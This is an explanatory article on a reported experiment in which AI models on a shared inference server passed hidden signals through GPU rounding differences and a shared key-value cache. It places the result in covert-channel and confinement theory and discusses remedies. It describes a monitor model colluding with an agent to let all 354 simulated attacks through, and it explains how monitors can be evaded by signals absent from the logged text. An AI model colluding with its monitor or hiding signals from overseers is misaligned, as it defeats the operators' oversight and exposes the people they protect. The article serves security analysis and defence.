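# Covert communication between sandboxed AI models through GPU rounding errors

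## What the researchers showed, and the background to it

In late November 2026, press reports described an experiment by Niranjan Deshpande and David Africa in which AI models passed hidden signals to each other through the computer that ran them. The models had no network link or files in common, but they shared an inference server, a program that runs trained models on graphics processors (GPUs) and answers requests from many users or agents. According to Downing's *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors* (2026), the signals travelled in rounding errors, the tiny differences between an exact result and the nearest number a computer can store. EconoTimes' *Shared vLLM Server Let 354 Simulated Attacks Bypass an AI Monitor* (2026) describes a second route, a shared cache of intermediate results that the server keeps for reuse. One of the models was assigned to watch for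 harmful actions. When the models coordinated through the server, that model let all 354 simulated attacks through.

The researchers tested a common arrangement. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can edit files, run programs or look things up. Operators usually confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. Two agents in separate sandboxes should not be able to affect each other, but they still can because the model itself usually runs outside the sandbox.

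### How a language model produces text

A language model is, mechanically, a very long calculation with fixed numbers in it. Training sets these numbers, the weights, and they stay the same while the model answers. The input is text cut into tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. The output is a list of scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary, rating how well each would continue the text. A standard formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

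$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. At $T=0.5$ the top token's probability rises to 88%. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes roughly 500 rounds.

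Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same text can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the server always picks the highest-scoring token and the answer should not vary. According to the paper, this happens even when people run vLLM or SGLang, two widely used open-source inference servers, on their own hardware. The result can depend slightly on what else the server is computing at the time, and one of the experiment's two signalling routes relies on that dependence.

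The model itself retains nothing between requests. Each request is a single text sent to the server for the model to continue, and that text must contain everything the model is to take into account, such as its instructions, the conversation so far, or the contents of a file. Deshpande and Africa's experiment showed that an operator who decides what text goes to each model still doesn't fully control what one model can learn from another.

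### Why the model runs outside the sandbox

An operator could put the model in the sandbox with everything else, and this works for a small model, but memory is an obstacle for larger ones. The weights have to be held in the GPUs' own memory, and at two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Akamai. The largest models need much more. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains how to run one model, GLM-5.3, across two linked machines, because models that large no longer fit on one.

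Anthropic ran 45 agents to find out whether they are better at finding software vulnerabilities when they cooperate. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files and programs), and all of them shared a forum for coordination. Giving each agent its own copy of even a 70-billion-weight model would take 6.3 terabytes of GPU memory in total. Much of that expensive hardware would also sit idle whenever an agent was waiting for a program to finish.

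A shared server avoids both problems. It loads the weights once and, as Akamai describes for vLLM, puts many users' prompts through the model in the same pass. Sexton (2026), in *Serving models at scale with vLLM*, lists the techniques that vLLM uses to keep GPUs busy, including continuously grouping requests into batches and reusing stored work when requests begin with the same text. The hidden signals passed through these two techniques.

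*Two Qwen3 Models on One DGX Spark* (Devashish, 2026) describes the same layout at hobby scale. The agents run on a workstation, and their models run on a separate small GPU machine on the same local network. As the agents multiplied and spread to more computers, they all sent their traffic to that one machine, and Devashish began fitting a second model onto it.

### One request, there and back

When an agent is asked to repair faulty code, for example, a controlling program called a harness assembles the first request from the instructions, the task, and a list of the tools the model may use. The harness sends this text to the inference server over a connection that the sandbox's rules permit.

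A large installation may have several workers, each with its own GPUs. *Reducing Batch Makespan for LLM Agent Workloads through Inference-Environment Coordination* (2026) describes a set-up using SGLang in which a router picks a worker for each request, partly by how many requests are already in progress. The worker then queues the request until it can join a batch. Two agents belonging to one operator may therefore run on the same GPUs or different ones, and their sandbox settings do not determine which.

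The GPUs compute the answer token by token and the server sends it back. If the answer contains a command, say to run the program's tests, the harness carries the command out inside the sandbox. This is where the sandbox has its effect: a command to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address fails. The harness adds the command's output to the text and sends the longer text off as the next request. *Reducing Batch Makespan* writes the whole run as an alternation,

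$$I_1 \to E_1 \to I_2 \to \cdots \to I_N$$

where each $I$ is a stage of inference on the server and each $E$ a stage of interaction with the agent's environment. (A run can also end on an $E$.) The next $I$ cannot start until the $E$ before it has finished.

Only the $E$ stages happen in the sandbox, which contains the agent's files and tools. The model's calculations, the $I$ stages, happen on a server whose GPUs, queue, batches and cache may be shared by everyone who sends it requests. So the phrase "sandboxed AI models" in Downing's headline is slightly imprecise.

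"No network" means that the experiment had no network connection between the two models. Each agent must still have some connection to the server, because it could not produce text without one. EconoTimes concludes that network controls, containers (a lightweight way to isolate programs from one another) and separate filesystems may not fully separate models that share computing resources.

### What a monitor does, and where it runs

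Agents take more actions than people have time to review, so operators have a second model review them. This monitor receives a proposed or completed action, usually with some of the history that led to it, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness blocks the action or alerts a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless actions, and a monitor that flags everything is useless. To check that a monitor works, operators can plant simulated attacks, here called honeypots, and count how many it flags.

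The monitor's check is an ordinary request to an inference server, containing a description of what the agent wants to do and a question about whether it is harmful. The operator has practical reasons to send it to the server already running, and the choice may not look like a security decision. If the monitor uses the same weights as the agent, the server needs no extra memory for them, whereas a separate copy of the 70-billion-weight model would take another 140 gigabytes. The agent's history may also contain private code or customer data that the operator would rather not send to an outside company. Finally, one server is less work to maintain than two.

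But the monitor is useful only if its judgments are independent of the model it monitors. Collusion, meaning secret cooperation between models against the purposes of the people running them, would defeat it. A signal that travels through the server's arithmetic or cache does not appear in the text that passes from agent to monitor, which is where people would naturally look for collusion because they can log and read it. Deshpande and Africa's monitor flagged most of the honeypots, so it was working by the usual test, but it let all the coordinated attacks through.

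### The public accounts

Downing's article appeared on Tom's Hardware, a news site about computer hardware, on November 26, 2026. Elias Mercer's article for EconoTimes followed less than twelve hours later, shortly after midnight UTC. Downing reports that two models on one vLLM server passed messages through rounding errors in GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. He adds that vLLM already has fixes for both channels, but neither is on by default. Mercer names the two researchers, gives the experimental figures, and lists the four servers on which they tried the methods, namely vLLM, SGLang, LMDeploy and TensorRT-LLM.

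Both reports give the figure of 354 attacks, but this is weak confirmation because both presumably rely on the same account by the researchers.

EconoTimes and Downing describe the monitor differently. EconoTimes writes that the attacks evaded the monitor and that the monitor missed them, while Downing's headline calls it a "colluding watchdog". Downing's wording fits the set-up better, since EconoTimes also attributes the failure to coordination between the models. A more capable monitor might do better if the problem is that the monitor cannot recognise an attack, but being better at recognising attacks doesn't help if it is cooperating with the attacker, and might even make it more useful to the attacker.

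The EconoTimes report gives no affiliation for either researcher. Its picture caption mentions a university laboratory in Berkeley, but the picture is credited to EconoTimes, and the article does not state where the work was done. *David Demitri Africa*, a profile page from the AI safety research programme MATS, describes a research scientist at an organisation called Resolution who studies the character and motivations of AI systems. He may be the same David Africa, but the profile does not mention the experiment.

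EconoTimes also doesn't name or link to a paper, and it leaves out basic facts, including which models took part and what instructions they had. Qwen, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a reasonable guess because it appears in the keywords attached to Downing's article. The "two models" may have been separate conversations with the same weights under different instructions, since a vLLM server ordinarily loads one set of base weights. That would be different from two independently trained systems finding a way to cooperate.

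## What a covert channel is

Computer security researchers used the term "covert channel" long before there were large language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. For example, a program that calculates income tax needs the customer's income figures, but the customer doesn't want those figures to go anywhere else. Lampson considered a program confined if it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it.

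Lampson distinguished leaks, which generally leave no trace, from the more ordinary risk that the program does its job badly, which shows up as wrong answers.

The tax program could leak the figures by keeping them until its owner next runs it, writing them to a file that the owner can read, or working them into the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program running at the same time might detect. Lampson sorted such leaks into storage channels (the file), legitimate channels (the bill) and covert channels (the load on the machine), and his original definition limited covert channels to those "not intended for information transfer at all".

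Security researchers have since come to count storage channels as covert too, and they now call the misuse of a legitimate channel information hiding, as Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. Millen describes a covert channel as a way for two processes that are not allowed to communicate to do so a few bits at a time, by affecting shared resources. This requires a deliberate sender, a receiver set up to look for the signal, and a medium that nobody provided for communication.

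### Why sharing makes confinement hard

Lampson rejects total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program, as impractical. Even reading from a disk or getting a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, the part of the operating system that divides the machine among programs. A workable rule has to let the program call others, provided that each of them is either confined too or trusted not to leak. The supervisor serves everybody, so nobody can confine it and the customer has to trust it. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible but hard to write, and doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

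In Deshpande and Africa's experiment, the inference server acts as the supervisor. The agents are confined only if the server gives none of them a way to affect another, but it uses batching and caching to keep the GPUs busy.

The two aims conflict. Sharing saves money because one user can have capacity that another isn't using, so what each user gets depends on what the others are doing. Removing that dependence usually means reserving capacity for each user and leaving part of it idle. A covert channel can therefore exist without a bug. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes one as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

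Millen had just proved that an operating-system kernel satisfied a standard security model when the kernel's designer explained how a program with access to secret data could signal to a less privileged one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but models of that sort cover who may read and write which data, and a disk quota is not data in that sense.

Sometimes a feature that makes a system reliable also creates a covert channel. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a database that acknowledges successful updates, because without acknowledgements users may lose data in a crash. If an update passes through a more secret part of the database, the acknowledgement also carries a little information back out. The paper concludes that designers can never totally eliminate covert channels from many practical high-security systems.

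### Side channels, steganography and silent agreement

A side channel leaks information that nobody is trying to send. Gu, Li and colleagues found one in commercial language-model services, which store work from earlier prompts to answer similar ones faster. If customers share that store, one may be able to tell that another recently sent a particular prompt. The researchers detected such sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI. The customer whose prompt leaks is a victim, but if that customer were cooperating with the one who detects it, the shared store would be a covert channel.

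Steganography hides a message inside permitted communication. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave the standard illustration in 1983, known as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, but only if he can read everything and it looks innocent. The prisoners accept, provided that they can check who wrote each letter, and they then have to hide their plan in the letters. Unlike the users of a covert channel, they are allowed to communicate, but not about escaping.

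Two parties can also coordinate without sending a message. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot talk to each other can often still make matching choices by picking an option that stands out to both of them, now called a Schelling point. Copies of one language model are well placed to do this because they have the same weights and so tend to pick the same options. For example, two copies asked to name a colour may well both name blue.

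An experimenter can tell this apart from a real channel by separating the two parties and then giving one of them new information. If the experimenter draws a colour at random and shows it to only one copy, the other cannot guess the colour better than chance unless something passes between them.

### Some test cases

A covert channel is a way for two parties who are forbidden to communicate to send messages through something they share that wasn't meant for communication. Suppose two tenants share a water pipe, and their landlord has forbidden them to speak. If they agree that a drop in water pressure at nine in the evening means the landlord has gone out, they have a covert channel. A side channel, by contrast, reveals information that nobody meant to send. For example, the downstairs tenant might notice the pressure drop at six every morning and conclude that the neighbour gets up early,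 though the neighbour only wanted a shower.

An accountant sends head office a monthly report, which a manager reads first. The accountant tips off a friend at head office about a takeover by choosing between two equally correct layouts. This is steganography because the message is hidden in a permitted report. Lampson's bill would also be called steganography under present usage.

If two sisters lose each other at a fair and both head for the big wheel, they have coordinated without a message. If one sister instead follows the other's umbrella above the crowd, the umbrella is a side channel, unless its owner is holding it up on purpose. In that case it is plain signalling rather than a covert channel, because nobody has forbidden the sisters to find each other.

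Two copies of a code-reviewing model run on separate machines, and both approve the same faulty program. They probably have the same blind spot. No information passed between them, so this isn't a covert channel, and if neither was trying to match the other, it isn't coordination either. A monitor with the same weights as the agent could miss an attack just because it shares the agent's blind spot, and moving it to another machine wouldn't help.

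The definition is unclear in some cases. For example, an agent may find a folder that the operator forgot to lock and leave a note there for another agent. Lampson would call this a storage channel, and under the wider modern usage it is a covert channel, even though the operator could close it simply by changing the file permissions.

### Where the November result falls

The signals between the two models were a covert channel in the modern sense. The models had no permitted connection, and the signal used batching and a cache, which exist to make computation cheaper. The sender was also willing, since EconoTimes describes the models as coordinating. Silent agreement is a poor explanation, because one model identified the colour that the other had selected from what were evidently eight equally likely options, and did so every time. (It would be a better one if the models had been free to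 settle on a favourite colour, but then the stated chance rate of one in eight would make little sense.)

The cache almost exactly fits the official US definition in NIST's *covert storage channel* entry, which describes a system feature that lets one party signal to another by writing, directly or indirectly, to a storage location that the other later reads. The rounding errors are closer to Lampson's load on the machine, because one program's activity disturbs another's. Processors have caches of their own, and agents in an OpenAI exercise built a channel in one, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

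The case of the monitor resembles the prisoners' problem, with the agent and the monitor as the prisoners and the operator as the warden. But the signal reportedly did not travel in the text, so the operator could have read every message without finding it.

The category determines which remedies might work. Giving the monitor its own server would close covert and side channels through the shared server, but it would not affect a message hidden in the agent's text. Rewording the text before the monitor sees it might disrupt some steganography, but it would not affect a signal through the server. Neither measure would stop two copies of a model from reaching the same choice through similar reasoning.

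### How much a channel can carry

Engineers measure a channel in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits. An eight-way choice therefore carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight options.

Noise lowers the figure. If $X$ is what the sender puts in and $Y$ is what the receiver gets, the information that passes in one use of the channel is

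$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the receiver's uncertainty, in bits, before the signal arrives and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left afterwards. The channel's capacity per use is the largest value that $I(X;Y)$ can reach when the sender is free to decide how often to send each option. A receiver that always identifies the right one of eight options has no uncertainty left, and gets the full 3 bits. One that is right nine times out of ten, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven options, gets about 2.25 bits. A receiver that is right only one time in eight is guessing, and gets none.

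Each round of an eight-way test can carry at most 3 bits, though the channel itself might be able to carry more. The channel's speed also depends on how often it is used. Three bits per use is 3 bits per second at one use per second, but only 0.05 bits per second at one use per minute.

Capacity is also an average over the long run, which makes it a poor guide to short messages. Moskowitz and Kang show this with an imaginary channel that keeps slowing down. Each use carries one bit without error, but the first use takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. After $n$ uses the channel has carried $n$ bits in $2^n - 1$ ticks, and the rate

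$$\frac{n}{2^n - 1}$$

falls to zero as $n$ grows. Its capacity per tick is therefore exactly zero, yet it delivers a perfect four-bit message in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers supplement capacity with a "small message criterion", which sets how many bits the system may leak, how accurately, and in how much time.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a similar distinction between two kinds of system. Some are breached as soon as a small, fixed amount of information leaks, while the security of others fails only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate.

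### Small signals and large harms

Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative to closing it, for customers who can accept some leakage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that this may protect the customer very little when capable AI agents are at both ends of the channel. Limiting the number of bits that get out need not limit the harm, because the agents can use those bits for whatever does the most damage.

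The argument needs four premises. First, some channel survives the operator's attempts to remove it. Second, the agents are strategic: they can reason about what to send and what will follow from it. Third, they share enough knowledge to agree on what a signal means without explaining it over the channel. Fourth, some short fact would do great harm if disclosed, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. If all four hold, the channel only has to carry the value of that fact, which may be a single bit.

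A Cold War example shows that even a short hidden message can matter. In 1978, the United States considered a plan to let the Soviet Union count U.S. Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, puts the number of missiles at 100. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report only whether a missile was there. Simmons noticed that the sensors' signed replies could hide further information. Ten extra bits could have identified one silo, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and that could have exposed the missiles to a first strike.

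The plan was never used, and ScienceBlogs (2018) reports some doubt about the background, including whether the missiles were Minutemen. This doubt does not affect the arithmetic. But the sensor's builders would have decided in advance what it should hide, so the sensor itself is not strategic.

This is a problem for Schroeder de Witt's contrast between agents and ordinary programs. Someone who writes a program to steal data will have it look for the valuable part. Millen made this point in passing, remarking that a 512-bit encryption key would not stay secret for long even at one bit per second. (It would take eight and a half minutes to leak.) The note's claim that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than a random fragment of a record is true of a program that leaks by accident, but not of one written to steal data. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that other researchers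 had already separated leakage from harm, and claims only that applying the distinction to confinement is new. AI agents seem to differ in that they might choose the damaging fact themselves during the task, without a programmer having picked it out beforehand.

The premise that some channel survives is better supported for steganography than for a shared server. Agents must produce text to be useful, and Schroeder de Witt cites work suggesting that sufficiently capable agents could hide messages in that text without being detected by a monitor with limited computing power. Rounding errors and a cache are specific mechanisms that engineers can change. The vLLM fixes that Downing mentions would close these two routes but would not rule out other channels.

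On shared knowledge, Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settle on the same conventions in coordination games. The note adds that, on preliminary evidence, independent agents depend on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge to reach compatible schemes. Agreeing on a meeting place is also much easier than agreeing that a tiny numerical disturbance in a server is a message and agreeing on what it means. If researchers or an attacker supply that agreement, the premise that the models share knowledge is trivially true.

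Whether communicating a short fact can cause harm depends on the task. For a monitor, it clearly can. A colluding monitor already sees the proposed action and only needs to know whether to let it through, which takes at most one bit per action, however long or complicated the attack is.

Other harms require leaking far more data. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits, which would take nearly 12,000 years to send at 3 bits per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) covers theft on this scale, in which a compromised inference server hides pieces of the weights in its replies to users, and notes that the method becomes more attractive as traffic grows. Limiting the channel's capacity is useful against such theft. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI safety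 research institute MIRI, considers limiting the hidden flow in and out of server racks to on the order of kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending the same weights would take about 35 years, although Millen's encryption key would still leak in half a second.

Schroeder de Witt concedes that ordinary limits on capacity often work as Lampson intended when the harm is spread over many bits. A limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm if any of these is true: the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the common knowledge to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact available. For a one-bit fact, meeting the last condition amounts to removing the channel.

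Even for large files, the protection covers only data sent through the covert channel itself. An agent could copy 140 gigabytes out of a data centre over an ordinary network connection if it had one and the monitor approved the transfer. A colluding monitor needs very little information to approve it.

The classical approach is more useful than this argument implies, though, because Moskowitz and Kang's criterion includes time and accuracy as well as length. Both matter when a monitor has to decide before an action goes ahead. A one-bit signal that arrives after the decision is useless to the attacker, and one that is often wrong will get some attacks caught. Slowing a channel or adding noise can therefore reduce the harm even when the message is only one bit long.

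## How requests on one server affect each other

Deshpande and Africa's models communicated through the batch, which is the group of requests that the GPUs compute together, and through the key-value cache, where the server stores intermediate results. EconoTimes writes that the hidden channel used "small, repeatable changes" associated with both. Researchers had documented side effects of batching and caching well before November 2026, mostly because they were concerned about reproducible results or customers' privacy.

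### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a three-digit decimal version, in which 3,450 becomes $3.45 \times 10^3$ and 0.486 becomes $4.86 \times 10^{-1}$. The format can hold very large and very small numbers, but the computer has to round any number that needs more than three significant digits.

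Suppose a computer of this kind has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, the first step gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and the second step does the same again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 \qquad\qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$$

The second answer is more accurate, but the computer followed its rounding rule correctly both times. Grouping can change the result of a sum in floating-point arithmetic, unlike in exact arithmetic, and longer sums can be grouped in more ways. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

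That test used numbers with about sixteen decimal digits, but language models typically use far fewer. A common format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits, so the three-digit computer is a fairly realistic example. Another 16-bit format, float16, keeps slightly more than three decimal digits, and the 32-bit format keeps about seven. GPUs keep the running total of a long sum in 32 bits and round it to 16 only when they store the result (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). This makes the discrepancies rarer and smaller but does not remove them.

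### Why the size of the batch changes the order

To produce one token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The GPU can use each weight it reads for every request in the batch, so up to a point, computing 32 requests together takes little longer than computing one.

The arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU has many processing units (132 in one version of NVIDIA's H100, according to Cankaya), and the multiplication kernel divides the work among them. With a large batch, there are more sums than units, so each unit can compute its sums from beginning to end.

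With a small batch, some of the GPU's units would sit idle. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a multiplication that produces a table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. If each unit takes a tile of 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, and more than half of the H100's units are idle. In that case, a well-written kernel splits the long sums into pieces, adds up the pieces on several units at the same time, and combines the partial totals.

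Splitting a sum changes how its terms are grouped. On the three-digit computer, a single unit adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100. If two units each add half of the terms, one gets 100 and the other gets 0.8, and the combined total is 101. The same request can therefore give different results, because the way the kernel divides the work depends on how many other requests are present.

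Besides multiplication, the same effect occurs in attention, the part of the calculation in which the model draws on earlier tokens. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on GPU kernels, gives the example of a kernel that cuts the earlier text into a number of pieces that depends on the batch size. Each layer of the model takes its input from the layer before, so a difference in the last digit at one layer alters the sums in the next. *LLM-42* (2026) describes small drifts building up in this way across layers and tokens.

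Engineers call a calculation batch-invariant if this does not happen. Write $f(x, B)$ for the scores that the server computes for request $x$ when it is part of batch $B$. The calculation is batch-invariant if

$$f(x, B) = f(x, B')$$

down to the last bit, for any two batches $B$ and $B'$ that contain $x$. For an ordinary language model the exact mathematics has this property, because nothing in the model's definition connects one request to another. The usual GPU kernels lack it.

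The shape of a batch can affect a request's results, but the content of the other requests does not. Cankaya compared one request's results in batches of different sizes and alongside different requests. The results often, but not always, changed with the batch size, and never changed with the text of the other requests.

The dependence on batch size can also disappear by accident at some text lengths. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested a small Qwen model and found that adding neighbours disturbed more than half of its prediction steps with texts of 256 tokens, but none with texts of 512. They warn that somebody who tested only at 512 would conclude that the problem did not exist. They also found that the same operations gave identical bits on Apple's graphics hardware, so the dependence comes from how engineers write kernels and is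 avoidable in floating-point arithmetic.

### Repeatable, not random

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a popular explanation for these differences, which it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, misses the actual cause. The explanation starts from the fact that a GPU's processing units work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. If each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition is unpredictable too.

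Running a language model rarely requires the operation that the hypothesis describes, which programmers call an atomic add. A kernel that uses atomic adds can give different results for the same input, but a kernel that splits up a sum normally combines the pieces in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time, even though the multiplication involved a lot of parallel work and rounding.

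A server will produce the same answers if it receives the same complete set of requests, grouped into the same batches. A user sees only their own request, so the answers seem to vary for no reason when other people's requests change the batch size. The same thing can happen on servers without GPUs, since kernels for other processors also adapt to the batch size.

Cankaya's tests support this account on a wider range of equipment. They used unmodified copies of vLLM and another common program, on texts typically 10,000 tokens long. The results were identical to the bit as long as the GPU type, software, number format and batch size stayed the same, even between cards rented from two different companies. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced these to particular kernels that do use atomic adds, and the same model became repeatable again on a different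 kernel.

Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several generations of NVIDIA GPUs bit by bit. That would be impossible if the differences were noise. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, an Amazon team (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) found the same repeatability in text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. Rerunning a classifier under identical conditions reproduced its scores exactly on every combination of hardware and software they tried.

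The distinction matters for the November experiment because an observer could learn nothing about the server's other work from random noise, whereas a disturbance that is always the same under the same conditions carries information about those conditions. Cankaya proposes using rounding errors as a fingerprint, so that an auditor can check which hardware, software and batch size actually produced an answer. On a busy server, though, other users' requests also change the batch, and no single user can predict when they will arrive.

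### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Most of these differences are far too small to matter to a reader. To see how often they change the text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The temperature was zero, so the model did not choose tokens at random.

The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which end after Feynman's date of birth and just before his birthplace. Of these, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences arose later in the text. Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing two different texts, and there is no particular reason for the rest to match.

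Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is the strongest part of the experiment, because removing the suspected cause also removed the effect. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one prompt and one model, and a different prompt might have produced far fewer or far more distinct answers.

Both continuations about Feynman were true, and the model evidently rated them almost equally. When rounding changes a word, the top candidates are usually this close. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 represents numbers in steps of 0.0625. Suppose the two best candidates have scores of 12.5 and 12.4375, one step apart. At a temperature of 1, and with no other candidates, their probabilities would be 51.6% and 48.4%. At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the first. If a different order of addition lowers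 the first candidate's score by one step and raises the second's by one, the server always picks the second.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how close the candidates have to be. They had a small Qwen model predict the next token at 32,640 points in existing text, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing, which ruled out ordinary run-to-run variation. Batching changed the top candidate at 62 points (0.19%).

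| Gap between the two best scores | Predictions | Changed by batching |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 or more | 31,235 | 0 |

Even among the near ties, more than 95% of the predictions stayed the same. How many change depends heavily on the number format. In a further comparison on one type of GPU, again over 32,640 predictions, batching changed 320 in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in the 32-bit format. The smallest change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed in the gap was exactly eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16. This is expected because bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision, and $2^3 = 8$.

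Changing one prediction in 500 can affect many answers, because an answer consists of many predictions and a single change can alter the rest of it. When the same researchers had a model solve school mathematics problems without any countermeasure, 53.8% of its answers differed in at least one token depending on whether it processed each problem alone or in a batch of 32.

The scores can also change without changing the output, so identical output is poor evidence that the batch had no effect. In the classifiers that Kasa and colleagues trained, changing the batch never altered the chosen category in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between categories, but the chosen category changed mainly when the top two were already close.

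### What the key-value cache stores

The other shared resource has to do with how a model uses the text it has already processed. For every token, and in every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, and then mixes the values in proportion to how well they match. For the token at position $t$, the result is

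$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of the lists that the model compares. The weights $a_{t,i}$ come from the same kind of formula that turns scores into probabilities when the model picks a word.

The sums stop at $t$, so a token can draw on what came before it but never on what comes after. Its key and value are therefore final as soon as the model has computed them, however long the text becomes, and the server can keep them. This saves an enormous amount of work. Take a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. Without stored keys and values, the server would have to process the whole text again for every new token, which adds up to 624,750 tokens. With them, it processes each token once, or 1,499 in all.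 (The last token of the answer needs no processing, because nothing follows it.)

For the same reason, a server can reuse keys and values between different requests. If two texts begin with the same tokens, the keys and values for that opening are the same in both, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one user asks an imaginary IT expert how to install Windows and another asks, in otherwise identical words, how to install Linux. The server can reuse everything up to the last word. But the texts have to match from the first token, because each key and value depends on everything that precedes it. "Help me translate this sentence into English" and "Translate this sentence into English" share most of their words, yet the server can reuse nothing.

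Agents benefit a great deal from this because almost all of each request in an agent's run repeats the one before. Different agents of the same kind also tend to start with the same long instructions.

Reuse saves memory as well as time. Wu and colleagues put the size of the cache at roughly one megabyte per token, though this varies with the model. At that size, 100 agents with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions would need 200 gigabytes if each had its own copy of the stored results, but only two gigabytes if they shared one. Memory is limited, so the server eventually has to discard entries, usually those unused for longest. A request can therefore speed up a later one by storing results that it can reuse, or slow it down by causing the server to discard results it would have reused.

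Users can notice reuse because the answer starts sooner when the server has less text to process. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites an early evaluation in which reuse made processing 1.5 to 10 times as fast on GPUs. Reuse can also show up in the price, since OpenAI gives a 90% discount on reused input for some of its models. Some services also report how many tokens they reused.

Data that one request leaves in the cache can affect a later request even if the first finished well before the second arrived, whereas batching requires both to be on the server at the same time.

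### Leaks through a shared cache

Most research on these effects concerns side channels, through which one customer of a service learns information about another. This is harder than what Deshpande and Africa's models had to do, because the victim does nothing to make the information easier to recover.

Wu and colleagues tried to reconstruct other users' prompts from a server with a shared cache. They tested three situations on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model running on one GPU. When the attacker knew a prompt's fixed template but not the personal details in it, the attack recovered some or all of the details 99% of the time. The average success rate was 98% when the attacker knew the details but not the template, and 95% when the attacker had no background knowledge. In one case, 60 requests were enough to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

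These are high rates, but the users were simulated and the researchers knew how the server worked. Success depended on how much memory the server had and how many requests it was handling. ByteDance, which employs some of the researchers, acknowledged the problem.

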